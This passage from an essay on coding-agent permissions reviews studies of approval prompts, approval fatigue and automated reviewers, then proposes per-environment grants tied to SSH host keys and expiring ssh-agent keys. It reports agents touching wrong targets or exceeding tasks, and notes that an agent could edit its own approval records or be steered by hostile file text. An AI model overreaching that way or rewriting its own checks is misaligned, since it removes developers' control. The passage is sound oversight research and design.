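*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, shows how often a reviewer would face such cases. The team gave Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode 2,208 prompts based on 69 operational tasks, with confirmation switched off. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where the agents acted, depending on the agent and model, they touched the wrong target or did more than the task required. Hints that a mistake would affect a shared or production system barely made them less likely to act. Many of the prompts were deliberately vague, so everyday rates should be lower, but the agents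 can't be relied on to notice on their own that they have reached a more dangerous system.

### Harm that the command doesn't show

The reviewer has to know what a command will do as well as whether the user consented to it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally removes old build files and rebuilds the project. In a project that defines `clean` differently, the same command deletes the source code. A reviewer that reads only the conversation and the command can't tell which will happen.

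Researchers tested auto mode on 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked the agent to run secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of them, compared with 71.6% for an agent with no approval step. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the rates were 14.8% and 19.7%. The agent and reviewer both ran on other companies' models instead of Claude, and the runs without approval used a different harness, so these figures reflect auto mode's design more than the product most people use.

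Wu and colleagues also tested their own alternative inside Claude Code, which first runs each command in a disposable copy of the environment and shows the reviewer what changed. With the same agent and reviewer models, the harm rate on the 102 tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. This is strong evidence that the reviewer had lacked information and had not simply been too lenient.

The comparison excludes Codex's Auto-review because, with the default sandbox, most of the harm in these tasks would have happened inside the workspace, where Auto-review doesn't review anything.

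Running a command first in a copy works for files on the developer's machine, but not for `ssh`. If the copy has no network access, the connection fails and the reviewer learns nothing about the command's effect on the server. If it has access, the command changes the real server before the reviewer decides.

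## How well people judge permission requests

Both automated reviewers and the developers they replace can misread consent or miss the harm in a command. A permission prompt protects developers only if they would refuse a dangerous request. In August 2026, Anthropic published several measurements of whether developers do this, in the same article that announced auto mode as Claude Code's default. Independent researchers have since added smaller studies.

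### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many of them click through by reflex. That may be true, but the figure doesn't establish it, because a developer who reads every request carefully will also approve nearly all of them if nearly all are for tests, builds and small edits.

Anthropic compares this with how users respond to Claude's plans. Users approve 61% of plans, so they don't say yes to everything. But developers often reject a plan just because they would rather do the job another way, and there is much less to disagree with in a request to run `npm test`. Reflexive clicking would produce a gap between the two rates, but careful reading could too.

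The approval rate may also be rising. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93% for Claude Code. If the two counts are comparable, refusals have fallen from 7% of prompts to 3%. People may be reading the prompts less, or Claude may be making fewer requests that deserve a refusal.

### The test with planted commands

Separating these explanations requires knowing which requests were bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

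Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that auto mode had allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows many similar prompts.

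This is weaker evidence of fatigue than it first appears, because each tester saw only one planted command. The comparison is therefore between different people, not between the same person when fresh and when tired. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

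Fatigue also doesn't explain most of the misses. Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. If showing fewer prompts only prevented fatigue, testers would still catch only about 17% of dangerous commands.

The setting probably made the testers do worse than developers would at work. They weren't using their own code or machines, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. On the other hand, knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The test also favoured auto mode by using only clearly dangerous commands. In the March evaluation, auto mode missed 17% of the overeager actions.

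Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these results to justify a change to it. The article doesn't list the planted commands, so it's hard for outsiders to judge how obvious they were. Even so, developers four times as vigilant as the testers would catch about 54% of such commands, well short of 89%.

### Developers who see fewer prompts

Many Claude Code users have set up allow rules so that they see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had manually created at least one for shell commands, and Anthropic says this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. It also says that 5% allow any shell command outright, in addition to the 43% with interpreter rules such as `Bash(python *)`.

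The 5% and 43% are probably also shares of all active terminal users, which would mean that almost everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one. They could instead be shares of the people with rules, in which case about a quarter of active users would have broad rules. Either way, many developers have given a standing approval that would cover commands they have never seen.

A quarter of interactive sessions start in `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips permission prompts. At some point, 62% of users have either used that mode or picked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% figure is hard to interpret because "don't ask again" might save a rule as narrow as `npm test *`.

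Fatigue could explain some of these choices. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which users overwhelmed by prompts granted more than they needed to. Anthropic says the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Developers who turn prompts off because there are too many don't appear in counts of how people answer them.

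### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant harm on the level of deleting rows from a production database.

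Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The gap also appeared at every other severity level the company tested.

These percentages come from sessions that the safety systems had flagged as suspicious, so they don't describe ordinary sessions. The comparison between modes is also uncertain, because developers chose their own mode and those who stayed with manual approval may have been doing riskier work. If the systems also flagged auto mode sessions in which the reviewer had already blocked the dangerous action, those sessions would lower auto mode's percentage without showing that its users were safer overall.

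It is also hard to judge human attention from this result because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the harmful actions had appeared in a permission prompt and how many had run under a saved allow rule. An action that ran under a saved rule would be a failure of the rule, since nobody had the chance to refuse it.

### An experiment with three permission designs

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of granting permission. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking an airport ride, were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

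One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model let eight of the necessary actions run and asked the participant about the other ten. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Participants' own rules |
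| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Extra actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Extra actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent on permissions, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest extra actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They also blocked fewer than the automated review group, but Yan found that this difference was not reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons.

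Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 extra actions that ran in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had to make those decisions during the day. They approved two thirds of the extra actions they saw.

A developer who relies on an ask rule for `ssh` is guaranteed a prompt, but the rule protects them only if they reject unsafe requests.

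The first two groups are easier to compare because the automated reviewer referred all seven extra actions, so both groups judged the same seven. The second group saw ten prompts instead of 18 because the reviewer had removed most of the routine ones. They approved slightly more of the extra actions, though the difference could be due to chance. Fewer prompts didn't make people noticeably better at judging the important ones, but the study took only about 11 minutes, so it can't show what would happen over a working day.

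Approving an extra action wasn't necessarily a mistake. Yan counts calling the airport to confirm the flight as overreach because the assigned task didn't include it, but many travellers would welcome the call. Between 84% and 100% of the people prompted about it, depending on the group, approved it. Other approvals are harder to explain this way. Participants in the third group got 56 prompts for actions they had said beforehand the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

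The money and messages weren't real, and the participants weren't developers. Yan also kept recruiting for the third group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without the extra people. The experiment compared whole designs, so it can't show why people who had written rules approved more. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control.

People in the first group caught about 60% of the extra actions, while the testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Yan's participants only had to judge requests, the prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions went beyond the task. Anthropic's testers also had code to work on, and received one planted command among many ordinary ones. The 13.6% therefore applies to one setting, though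 that setting is closer to how developers see prompts at work.

### What developers say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same patterns held more widely. Of the 107 who answered the detailed questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher.

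The interviews give some idea of how this happens. One practitioner worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing so many similar requests. Another approves requests without much thought when rushing to deliver. A third complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using a faster tool.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools shouldn't treat repeated approval as proof of a stable preference. This matters for any coding agent that learns from past answers or offers a lasting rule after several approvals, because the developer may have considered only the first request and approved the rest out of habit.

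The other survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), concerns the difference between checking code and checking actions. In August and September 2026, 203 users of coding agents reported how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these users, 64% said they did so often or very often for at least one type.

The survey found little sign that developers who review an agent's code carefully also review its actions carefully. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, and the difference wasn't statistically reliable. A colleague can look at a code change later because it stays in the project, but the effect of a command on a server may never appear in the code.

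Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line displays of code changes, were a partial exception. They were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to secrets or regulated data, and changes to production configuration. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Among respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't prove that awareness makes people careless, because the survey doesn't show which came first. But it gives little support to the idea that warning developers about agents will make them read the permission prompts.

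People most often approved actions without close review when these involved access to the internet, external services or connected tools (36%), and least often when they involved reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%). An `ssh` command would probably belong to the first group. Most requests in that group are likely to be ordinary downloads and searches, so people could easily mistake a login to a production server for another of these.

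Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own behaviour. Wu and colleagues discarded most of their 583 submissions, 251 of them for being completed suspiciously fast. They didn't ask about saved allow rules. They also point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable.

Developers' belief that they read permission prompts carefully also seems to be weak evidence that they would notice a bad one. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, whereas the testers, who were different people asked different questions, missed 86% of clearly dangerous commands. The surveys are more useful for learning what developers think should matter.

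### Whether the place matters to developers

By their own account, the place matters a great deal. Salerno and colleagues asked what made practitioners more or less willing to grant a request:

| Circumstance or request | Survey answer |
| --- | --- |
| Read-only access | 98% more likely to grant |
| A controlled or isolated environment | 82% more likely to grant |
| Clearly limited access | 81% more likely to grant |
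| A request to delete files | 69% less likely to grant |
| A request that doesn't fit the task | 67% less likely to grant |
| Access to sensitive data | 62% would never grant |
| Administrator (root or sudo) access | 56% would never grant |

Some interviewees said they would not allow the agent to work in production or cloud environments. Others said they pay less attention when it works in a sandbox, which is sensible if the sandbox does contain it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of respondents wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

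These answers support part of the complaint about the blanket shell approval in the laptop example. The developer gave that approval in a setting where mistakes would do little harm, and most practitioners say this sort of setting affects their decision.

Developers don't necessarily review permission requests carefully, even when they want the agent to ask or when the stakes are high. Wu and colleagues' survey included 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, this group reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did.

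### Whether a first answer predicts the next one

Smartphone research has directly tested whether people's answers to permission requests change with the circumstances. Since version 6, Android has prompted the user the first time an app requests a sensitive kind of data, such as location, and applied the user's answer to the app's later requests. Researchers call this ask-on-first-use. A session approval in a coding agent works similarly, although it can cover a far wider range of actions.

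*Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which 36 people used modified phones as their own for a week. The phones took occasional screenshots and logged every time an app used protected data. In one logged case, Spotify scanned for nearby wireless networks while the user was playing Solitaire. At the end of the week, participants looked at screenshots from their own phones and said whether they had expected the access and whether they would have blocked it.

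Participants wanted to block over a third of the requests, and at least 80% of them wanted to block at least one. Their answers depended mainly on how private the data was and whether they understood why the app needed it, but also on whether the app was visible on screen at the time.

A later, larger study, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017), collected data from 131 people for an average of 32 days each. About once a day, participants answered a phone prompt about whether they would have allowed something an app had just done. They would have refused 60% of these requests. Applying a person's first answer to later requests from the same app for the same kind of data gave the right result 84% of the time.

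The first answer was therefore useful, since always refusing would have been right only 60% of the time. But it was still wrong for about one request in six. The researchers then built a model that predicted each decision from the person's past decisions and the circumstances of the request, including which app was on the screen, and asked the user when it was unsure. It was right 96.8% of the time, so most of the errors of ask-on-first-use were predictable from information the phone already had.

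The 2017 paper also cites a much worse result from the 2015 study, in which ask-on-first-use failed to meet users' expectations over half the time. The two figures are hard to reconcile, possibly because the 2015 participants judged screenshots up to a week old, while those in 2017 answered soon after the event. The safest conclusion seems to be that a first answer often holds for later requests, but not often enough to count as consent to all of them.

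### What carries over from phones

The basic problem is much the same for apps as for coding agents. Wijesekera and colleagues describe a user who lets an app see their location for a feature they want. The app then uses the same permission for advertising. The permission's wording covers both uses, much as "all commands" covered the production server in the laptop example.

Asking for permission every time would interrupt users often. Phone apps use protected data so frequently that, by the Android researchers' figures, leaving even 10% of the decisions to the user would mean a prompt every three minutes. Coding agents also make many requests in a short time, and a prompt for each would soon become routine. The researchers wanted to reserve prompts for requests that were likely to surprise the user.

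The 84% figure doesn't apply to session approvals in coding agents, because it describes particular apps requesting a few fixed kinds of data, whereas a shell command can do almost anything. A developer's first approval of `npm test` may predict extremely well whether they would approve the next `npm test`, but hardly at all whether they would approve a production login.

Another difference is that an app may collect data for its maker's benefit, while a coding agent is usually trying to finish the user's task. A developer therefore has more reason to approve an unexpected request, especially since refusing may stop the work. Refusing had no consequences for the Android participants, who were answering a survey question about something that had already happened. This may be one reason why they refused 60% of requests while Claude Code users refuse 3%.

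Coding agents can also do a different kind of harm. The Android studies were about privacy, and a person who regrets sharing their location can at least stop sharing it. But stopping an agent after it has deleted a production database doesn't bring the data back. A one-in-six error rate might be tolerable for many phone permissions but unacceptable for a few actions on servers.

### No measurements for a new host

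None of these studies measured how people answer a prompt that appears because an agent has reached a new host. The closest findings are the survey answers about isolated environments and production code, but neither survey showed people an actual request to log into an unfamiliar server.

Such a prompt might do better than the average one because it would be rarer and could name something concrete that the developer recognises, such as `prod-1`. But the early testers in Anthropic's study missed most of the dangerous commands before fatigue had much time to set in, and the participants in Yan's second group did not measurably benefit from seeing fewer prompts. Wu and colleagues list as hypotheses for future research that people review less closely as requests pile up and that a preview of an action's effects leads to better decisions.

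A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. Developers could work through a long session of routine prompts in which the agent at some point asks to run an `ssh` command on a server unrelated to the task. Half the developers would see the ordinary shell prompt, and half would see one that identifies the server as new. The test would also need to include requests for servers the task does require, because otherwise a prompt that made people refuse every login would look successful.

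## How approval for each environment can be built

A coding agent could keep separate permissions for each environment, so that approving every shell command on a laptop would not approve any on a server. The design below combines existing features of SSH, Claude Code and sudo, a Unix program that lets a permitted user run a command as another account, usually the administrator. The documentation for the coding agents discussed so far does not describe the whole combination, and how developers would respond to it is unknown.

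### What a grant would record

Each grant would be a record of the action, the environment, the duration and the person who gave it.

Sudo already uses similar fields. An old edition of Gratisoft's *Sudoers Manual* describes how an administrator can define groups of users, accounts they may act as, hosts and commands. Sudo handles time separately. According to the Sudo project's manual, after a user types their password, sudo writes a record containing the user's ID, the terminal session and a time stamp.

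The environment field is modelled on OpenSSH, which lets a user limit an SSH key to a named account on a named host (Miller, 2022, *SSH agent restriction*).

Two of the research systems Michael and Roesner surveyed, IsolateGPT and GAAP, already save a user's answer and apply it mechanically to later requests. With approval for each environment, a saved answer would apply only in the environment where the user gave it.

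| Field | A grant for the laptop | A grant for a server | Where the idea comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action | Any shell command | Printing the end of one log file | Claude Code's rules, sudo's command groups |
| Environment | This laptop, as `dana` | `prod-1`, as `deploy` | OpenSSH's limits on keys |
| Duration | Until the session ends | 30 minutes | Sudo's time stamps |
| Given by | Dana, in this session | Dana, in this session | Sudo's record of user and terminal |

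The last field is useful because some permissions, such as the allow rules that colleagues commit to a repository, come from other people. If each record named its author, the developer could list the inherited grants and remove any that made sense only on a colleague's machine.

### The decision procedure

The harness would run the same check on every tool call:

```
destination = identify(tool_call)
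grants      = unexpired grants made for this destination
bans        = prohibitions from every environment

if a ban covers the action:          refuse
else if a grant covers the action:   run
else:                                ask, and name the destination
```

For a local command, the destination is the laptop, so `npm test` would keep running under the laptop's grant. If the harness can't identify the destination, no grant applies and it prompts the developer for approval.

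Checking bans first follows Claude Code's order. Applying a ban too widely usually wastes some of the developer's time, which is less serious than letting through a command that nobody can undo, as an overly broad permission can. Still, a ban on restarting services that was meant for production would also stop the agent from restarting them on a test machine until someone rewrote the ban to name a host.

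The action is the command that runs at the destination. In `ssh prod-1 rm app.log`, that is `rm app.log`, so a ban on `rm` would apply even though the laptop only runs `ssh`. The harness would have to separate the remote command from the rest of the line, and ask the user whenever it couldn't do so reliably.

Developers could build part of this in Claude Code with a hook that refuses any `ssh` command to a host that isn't on their list. Anthropic says that a hook placed before tool calls runs even for calls that an allow rule or `bypassPermissions` would approve, and that its refusal is final. A hook's approval, however, can't override a deny or ask rule.

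An environment check has to run before the allow rules. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building applications on Claude Code, lets an application supply its own approval function, but calls it last, after the allow rules. If the user had allowed `Bash(*)`, an environment check in that function would miss every `ssh` command.

### Identifying an environment

A host's name is a poor identifier. SSH Communications Security notes that its client treats `alpha`, `alpha.example.com` and the machine's numeric address as different hosts, and does the same for different ports. If grants were tied to names, a developer who had approved `alpha` would get a needless prompt for `alpha.example.com`. More seriously, if `alpha` came to refer to a different machine, the grant would apply to that machine too, as a saved `ssh` rule would.

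SSH has a better identifier, the host key. According to OpenBSD, each host has its own key, and the client compares it with a stored copy at every connection. The harness could look up the alias in the laptop's SSH settings, find the stored key and attach the grant to that key. The prompt would still display the name, since people are unlikely to recognise a host key by sight.

The account belongs in the identifier too, so `root` and a read-only account on the same server would count as two environments.

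Host keys need some upkeep. Miller points out that one host may have several keys and several names, and that OpenSSH can limit a user's key to a host only if the host's keys are already on the user's machine. Organisations can reduce this work with host certificates, which they create by signing every server's key with a central key. The user's machine then needs only the central key to recognise the servers by name.

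Other environments need different identifiers:

| Environment | Local label that can change | More stable identifier | Identity to record with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote host | Host name or alias | Host key | Login account |
| Container | Container name | The container's ID and the machine running it | User inside the container |
| Kubernetes cluster | Name in the client's settings | The server's address and certificate authority | User and namespace |
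| Cloud account | Profile name | The provider's account number | User or role |

Developers often delete and rebuild containers, and each rebuilt container has a new ID, so a grant tied to a container's ID would lapse several times a day. For a disposable test container, the grant could instead name the project's container definition, but that would be unwise for a container that holds or mounts real data.

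Limiting a grant to one cloud account can still leave it too broad. If a company keeps its test and production databases in the same account, the account number doesn't distinguish them, so the grant would also have to name the database.

### The precedent of SSH

When an SSH client first connects to a host, it has no stored key to check the host's key against. It shows the host's name, address and key fingerprint and prompts the user to accept them, as in the example in Oracle's *Working With known_hosts*. The client stores an accepted key in the `known_hosts` file and doesn't prompt for it again.

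If a host's key later changes, `ssh` warns the user and disables password login so that an impostor can't use the login to get around the encryption, according to IBM's *Host key checking*. An approval system could likewise prompt the user once, at first contact with a host, and not again while the host's key stays the same. If the key changed, the system would suspend every grant for that host.

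SSH's history also shows how such prompts fail. Red Hat's *Event Sequence of an SSH Connection* warns that the client can't tell the intended server from a false one on the first connection. It advises users to check with the server's administrator, but most people presumably accept without checking.

Warnings about changed keys are hard to act on because the usual text lists both an attack and a new key as possible causes. In *How to ignore ssh known_hosts*, a forum user removes the warning by deleting and recreating SSH's configuration, and admits not knowing what was wrong.

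People can also turn off the first question. Linux Audit's *SSH StrictHostKeyChecking option* describes the `accept-new` setting, which saves users from having to accept keys when they connect to many systems. Developers who create new test machines every day would want a similar setting in a coding agent.

The SSH prompt helps the user check that a machine is the one they meant to reach, but it doesn't check whether the agent should use that machine for the current task. In the laptop example, the developer had logged into production many times, so the host was already in `known_hosts` and `ssh` connected without a prompt. The harness would need its own list of hosts approved for the agent, separate from `known_hosts`.

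### The precedent of sudo

A grant can be limited in time and to one session, as sudo does. After a user types their password, sudo doesn't ask again for five minutes by default, according to Arch Linux's *SUDOERS_TIMESTAMP(5)*. It keeps a separate record for each terminal, so a password typed in one window doesn't count in another. Ubuntu distributes a version with a default of 15 minutes.

For a coding agent, the session would take the place of the terminal. If a developer approved `prod-1` in one session, a second agent working on something else in another window would still have to ask for approval.

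An agent's permission grants should end at a fixed time after approval, rather than renewing with each use as sudo's do. According to the Linux manual page *sudoers_timestamp(5)*, every command run through sudo renews the time stamp, so the limit measures time since the last use. That suits a person, who stops typing when they leave the desk, but an agent that runs a command every few seconds could keep a five-minute grant active all day.

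A timed grant should use the kind of clock sudo uses where possible, one that never moves backwards and keeps counting while the computer is suspended. A 30-minute grant would then expire over lunch even if the developer closed the laptop.

### Where to enforce the limit

A harness can check the command's text before running it. Other software can check the connection the command opens or the credential it uses to log in.

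| Place | What the check can see | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command text | The requested command and, usually, the host's name | A script or program can contact a machine that the text doesn't name |
| Network connection | The address and port, whichever program opened the connection | It usually can't see the account or the encrypted command, and several environments can share an address |
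| Credential | The account and, with SSH, the host's key | It has no control over what happens after login, or over other credentials |

A command's text is the best source for an approval prompt because it shows what the agent is trying to do, but it is a weak barrier. *Permissions and bounded context*, a workshop guide for researchers who use Claude Code, warns that shell patterns "gate intent, not effect". In the guide's example, one project's settings allow `ssh gamma1 uptime` and the same harmless command on five other named machines, so each rule grants one action on one host. But the same list allows any `python` command, and a Python program can open its own connections.

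A network check doesn't depend on the wording, so it would detect a connection opened by that Python program. Cloud accounts are harder to tell apart this way, because a provider may serve many customers' accounts from the same address. A request that deletes a test database and one that deletes a production database can look alike from outside the encrypted connection.

The credential check that Miller describes takes place in `ssh-agent`, a program unrelated to AI agents. It holds a user's private keys and signs login requests with them, so other programs can use a key without reading it. Since OpenSSH 8.9, a user can restrict where a key may be used when adding it. The command `ssh-add -h "perseus@cetus.example.org" ~/.ssh/id_ed25519` limits the key to the account `perseus` on that host.

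When a program requests a signature, `ssh-agent` reads the account name from the request and compares the host's key with the permitted ones. If the key matches none of them, `ssh-agent` refuses to sign, regardless of how the developer or the model worded the command.

This protects only the copy of the key inside `ssh-agent`. If an unprotected key file is also on the disk, `ssh` can use that instead. Miller also notes that `ssh-agent` logs the reason for a refusal only in debug logs that are hidden by default. A coding agent would see only a failed login and might waste time trying to repair it, so the harness should check first and explain any refusal.

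The text and credential checks work better together. The harness could use the command's text to write the approval prompt and, after the developer approves `prod-1`, add a key to `ssh-agent` that works only for that host and account. OpenSSH can make keys expire, so the key could expire when the grant does. If a script tried to reach another server with that key, the login would fail even though the harness hadn't detected the attempt.

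SSH agent forwarding lets programs on a remote host use the keys on a user's laptop to log in to other servers. OpenSSH can limit which servers a forwarded key works on, but Miller warns that anyone who controls the intermediate host can still use the key to reach the permitted servers. A grant for `web1` should therefore leave forwarding off unless the developer also approves the next host.

### The laptop and the server again

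Under this design, the developer's approval of all shell commands creates a record for the laptop. The agent edits files and runs tests for 40 minutes without another prompt. It then asks to run a command that prints part of a log on `prod-1`, using the `deploy` account.

The harness identifies the server by its host key. No ban covers the command, but no grant exists for `deploy` on `prod-1` either, so the harness shows a prompt:

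```
Run a command on another machine?

Host:      prod-1 (not yet approved in this session)
Account:   deploy
Command:   tail -n 200 /srv/app/app.log
Purpose, according to the agent:
           find out why one test still fails

Your approval of all shell commands covers this laptop only.

1. Run this command once
2. Allow this exact command on prod-1 as deploy for 30 minutes
3. Don't run it
4. Don't run it, and block prod-1 for this session
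```

If the developer picks the first option, the command runs and no grant remains. The second option leaves a grant that covers only the log command. With either option, a later request to restart the application on `prod-1` would bring another prompt. Tests on the laptop continue as before.

The prompt shows the host first because it is the new information. Miller explains that `ssh-agent` could already ask the user to confirm each use of a key, but its popup couldn't show the destination, so an attacker who knew when the user was likely to open a connection could slip in their own request. Even without an attacker, a developer answering a stream of shell prompts that don't show the host could approve a command on the wrong one.

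The prompt attributes the purpose to the agent because the model writes it, and the purpose may be wrong or influenced by hostile text in a file. The harness should look up the host and account itself and fill them in. It can add the word "production" only if someone has labelled the server that way.

The sentence about the laptop corrects a likely misunderstanding about the earlier approval. Michael and Roesner cite a survey of commercial web agents that found that the authorisation that takes effect is broader than what users authorise in the interface. None of the four options reaches beyond `prod-1`, because an option such as "allow all SSH commands" would recreate this mismatch with one keypress.

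### Fewer interruptions

A task that involves ten servers could bring ten prompts, which developers might answer as carelessly as any others. The simplest remedy is to declare the hosts at the start. A developer could write "this task may use `test-1` and `test-2` as `deploy`" and confirm the list once. Claude Code's auto mode already accepts a list of trusted infrastructure, though the list informs the automated reviewer.

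*Permissions and bounded context* sensibly recommends starting with a minimal set of rules and approving in advance only operations that the user has already performed by hand. This can help developers avoid declaring every server they might need.

Grouping similar machines would reduce the number of rules. Sudo's host groups let an administrator write one rule for several hosts, and the six `uptime` rules in the guide could likewise become one. Ideally, a person would decide which machines belong to a group, because if membership depended on a name pattern such as `test-*`, anyone who could name a server could also extend the agent's permission to it.

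OpenSSH has a cautious version of this. In the mailing-list thread *Please help test recent changes*, Ángel (2022) suggested limiting a key to hosts under `prod.example.com`. Miller replied that this mostly worked already, because `ssh-add` expands the pattern into the matching host keys available to it. A server whose key becomes available later would presumably need a new entry, which is safe but tedious for a team that replaces its test machines daily. Host certificates would suit that team better.

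Read-only grants could cover many routine requests, such as checking whether a machine is running or how full its disk is. They are most dependable when enforced through a read-only login account, because a list of harmless commands may have gaps. Each grant should still name its host, because reading a customer database on production can do harm even if nothing changes.

Expiry by itself adds prompts, but a developer can reasonably give a wider grant when it will end soon. For example, permission to run every command on `test-1` for the afternoon may save dozens of narrower approvals.

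### A deployed relative: PegasusAI Studio

PegasusAI Studio is a web platform where scientists use coding agents to write and run large computations on shared computers. Its approval policy resembles part of this design. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes. At "approve", the default, it makes changes and runs commands but needs the user's confirmation for some of them. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation.

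At the default level, the agent can read freely and edit files in the user's workflow and data folders. Writing anywhere else in the home directory always requires approval, because the agent could otherwise change its own permission settings. The records of what the user has approved for each environment would need the same protection, since an agent that could edit them could approve its own access to a server.

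Submitting a workflow from the user's own container to the shared machines also requires approval every time, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine shell commands. The laptop example lacks this limit.

Studio applies this limit to the action, whatever the destination. Users choose separately whether a workflow runs on the platform's shared pool or on nodes they have borrowed from another cluster, and the agent needs confirmation to submit it in either case. Studio doesn't save approvals for destinations. This is probably tolerable because one submission can start many jobs. In one case study, a reconstruction of the first black hole image, a single submission ran 55 jobs. Under the same rule, an agent that sends SSH commands one at a time would need a prompt for each command.

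The platform also limits the agent through credentials. It creates a new scheduler token for the user at the start of each session, and the agent's processes run as that user, so the agent never has more access than the user does. But the scheduler's records also attribute the agent's jobs to the user, so they don't show which of the two submitted a job. Similarly, a server can't distinguish an `ssh` command typed by a developer from one typed by an agent.

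Thareja and colleagues say the policy's users have mainly been Studio's developers and collaborators familiar with Pegasus, the underlying workflow system, so it has had little exposure to ordinary users. The case studies show that the approval step works as intended, but don't report how often users refused a submission or how carefully they read the requests. The team hasn't moved any kind of action to "autopilot", and says it would first need evidence that the agent can carry out that action reliably without human correction. Studio now records what happens after each failed run and asks users whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem, but the team had no answers to evaluate when it wrote the paper.

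## Whether a new environment should require fresh consent

The case for a fresh prompt when an agent first reaches another machine or cloud account rests on three premises:

1. A grant covers only what the developer could foresee when giving it.
2. A remote host can differ from the laptop in who owns it, whether people can undo mistakes there, who else uses it and which credentials it holds.
3. An agent reaches a new environment rarely enough that a prompt costs little.

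If all three hold, the approval of all shell commands in the laptop example doesn't extend to the production server, and the harness can easily find out whether the developer wants it to. The argument also depends on the developer judging the new request well enough to make the prompt worthwhile, which may be its weakest part.

### What a developer could foresee

The blanket approval covers the server if a grant extends to everything a shell user could foresee. A grant limited to the actions the developer had in mind would cover almost nothing, because people use agents so that they don't have to think of each command beforehand.

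A workable standard between these two is that a grant covers the kinds of consequences a reasonable developer would expect from the task and the earlier prompts. In the laptop example, it would cover broken source files and wasted time, but not an outage for paying customers.

Some practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues already give blanket approvals but keep certain tools, commands, credentials or sensitive code off limits. In the same study's survey, 22% refuse blanket permission and prefer a prompt each time. Developers can write exceptions to a blanket approval, but the approval menu doesn't mention other machines, which weakens the case for treating the lack of an exception as consent.

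The first premise also applies to surprises on the laptop. If a colleague changes the project's test script to delete the developer's documents, the developer who approved `npm test *` didn't foresee that either. The premise therefore supports a prompt for any unexpected kind of harm, and a new environment matters only if it makes such harm more likely.

### How a remote host differs

For some developers, a new environment hardly requires fresh consent. In *SSH Is Not a Desktop*, Lhotka (2026) describes connecting from his laptop to two desktop computers in his own office, where he wants to run Claude Code because they have his tools and repositories. If an agent on the laptop logged into one of them, it would be working on another machine that belongs to him.

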